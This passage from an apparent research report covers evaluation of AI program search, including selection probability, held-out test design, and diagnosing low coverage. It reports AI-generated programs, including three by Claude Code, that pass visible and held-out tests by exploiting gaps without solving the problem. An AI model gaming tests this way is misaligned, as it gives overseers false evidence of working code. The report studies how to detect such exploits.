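| The measured score rises or stays high while the held-out result falls | Exploits | Inspect the winners and repair the evaluator |

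This doesn't require a new experiment for every N. If a pool of M independent candidates contains c correct ones, a random selection of N includes at least one of them with probability

1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct candidates in a pool of 100, for example, ten candidates include a correct one 19% of the time. In evolutionary search, candidates depend on earlier ones, so one has to resample whole runs, as Oved and colleagues did. The results say little about values of N much larger than those tested, because a rare exploit may not have appeared yet.

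The held-out check should also be a different kind of test from those the search uses. Gabor and colleagues held out a random part of the same test suite. Because the two parts had the same gaps, three of Claude Code's programs passed both without solving the problem in general. Zhao and colleagues' held-out tests are more informative because they combine features that the visible tests mostly check separately. But a program that passes them all can still have other errors, since the set is finite.

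In evolutionary search, coverage can be low because the model is too weak or because an exploit displaced the programs that would have led to a solution. Telling these causes apart requires running the search again with a better evaluator and the same model, then with a better model and the original evaluator, and comparing the held-out results.

Zhao and colleagues did the first half of this by adding visible tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap between visible and held-out results fell from 35 percentage points to 9, so weak tests had been a large part of the problem. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks, probably because the agent couldn't make the features work together even when the tests required it.
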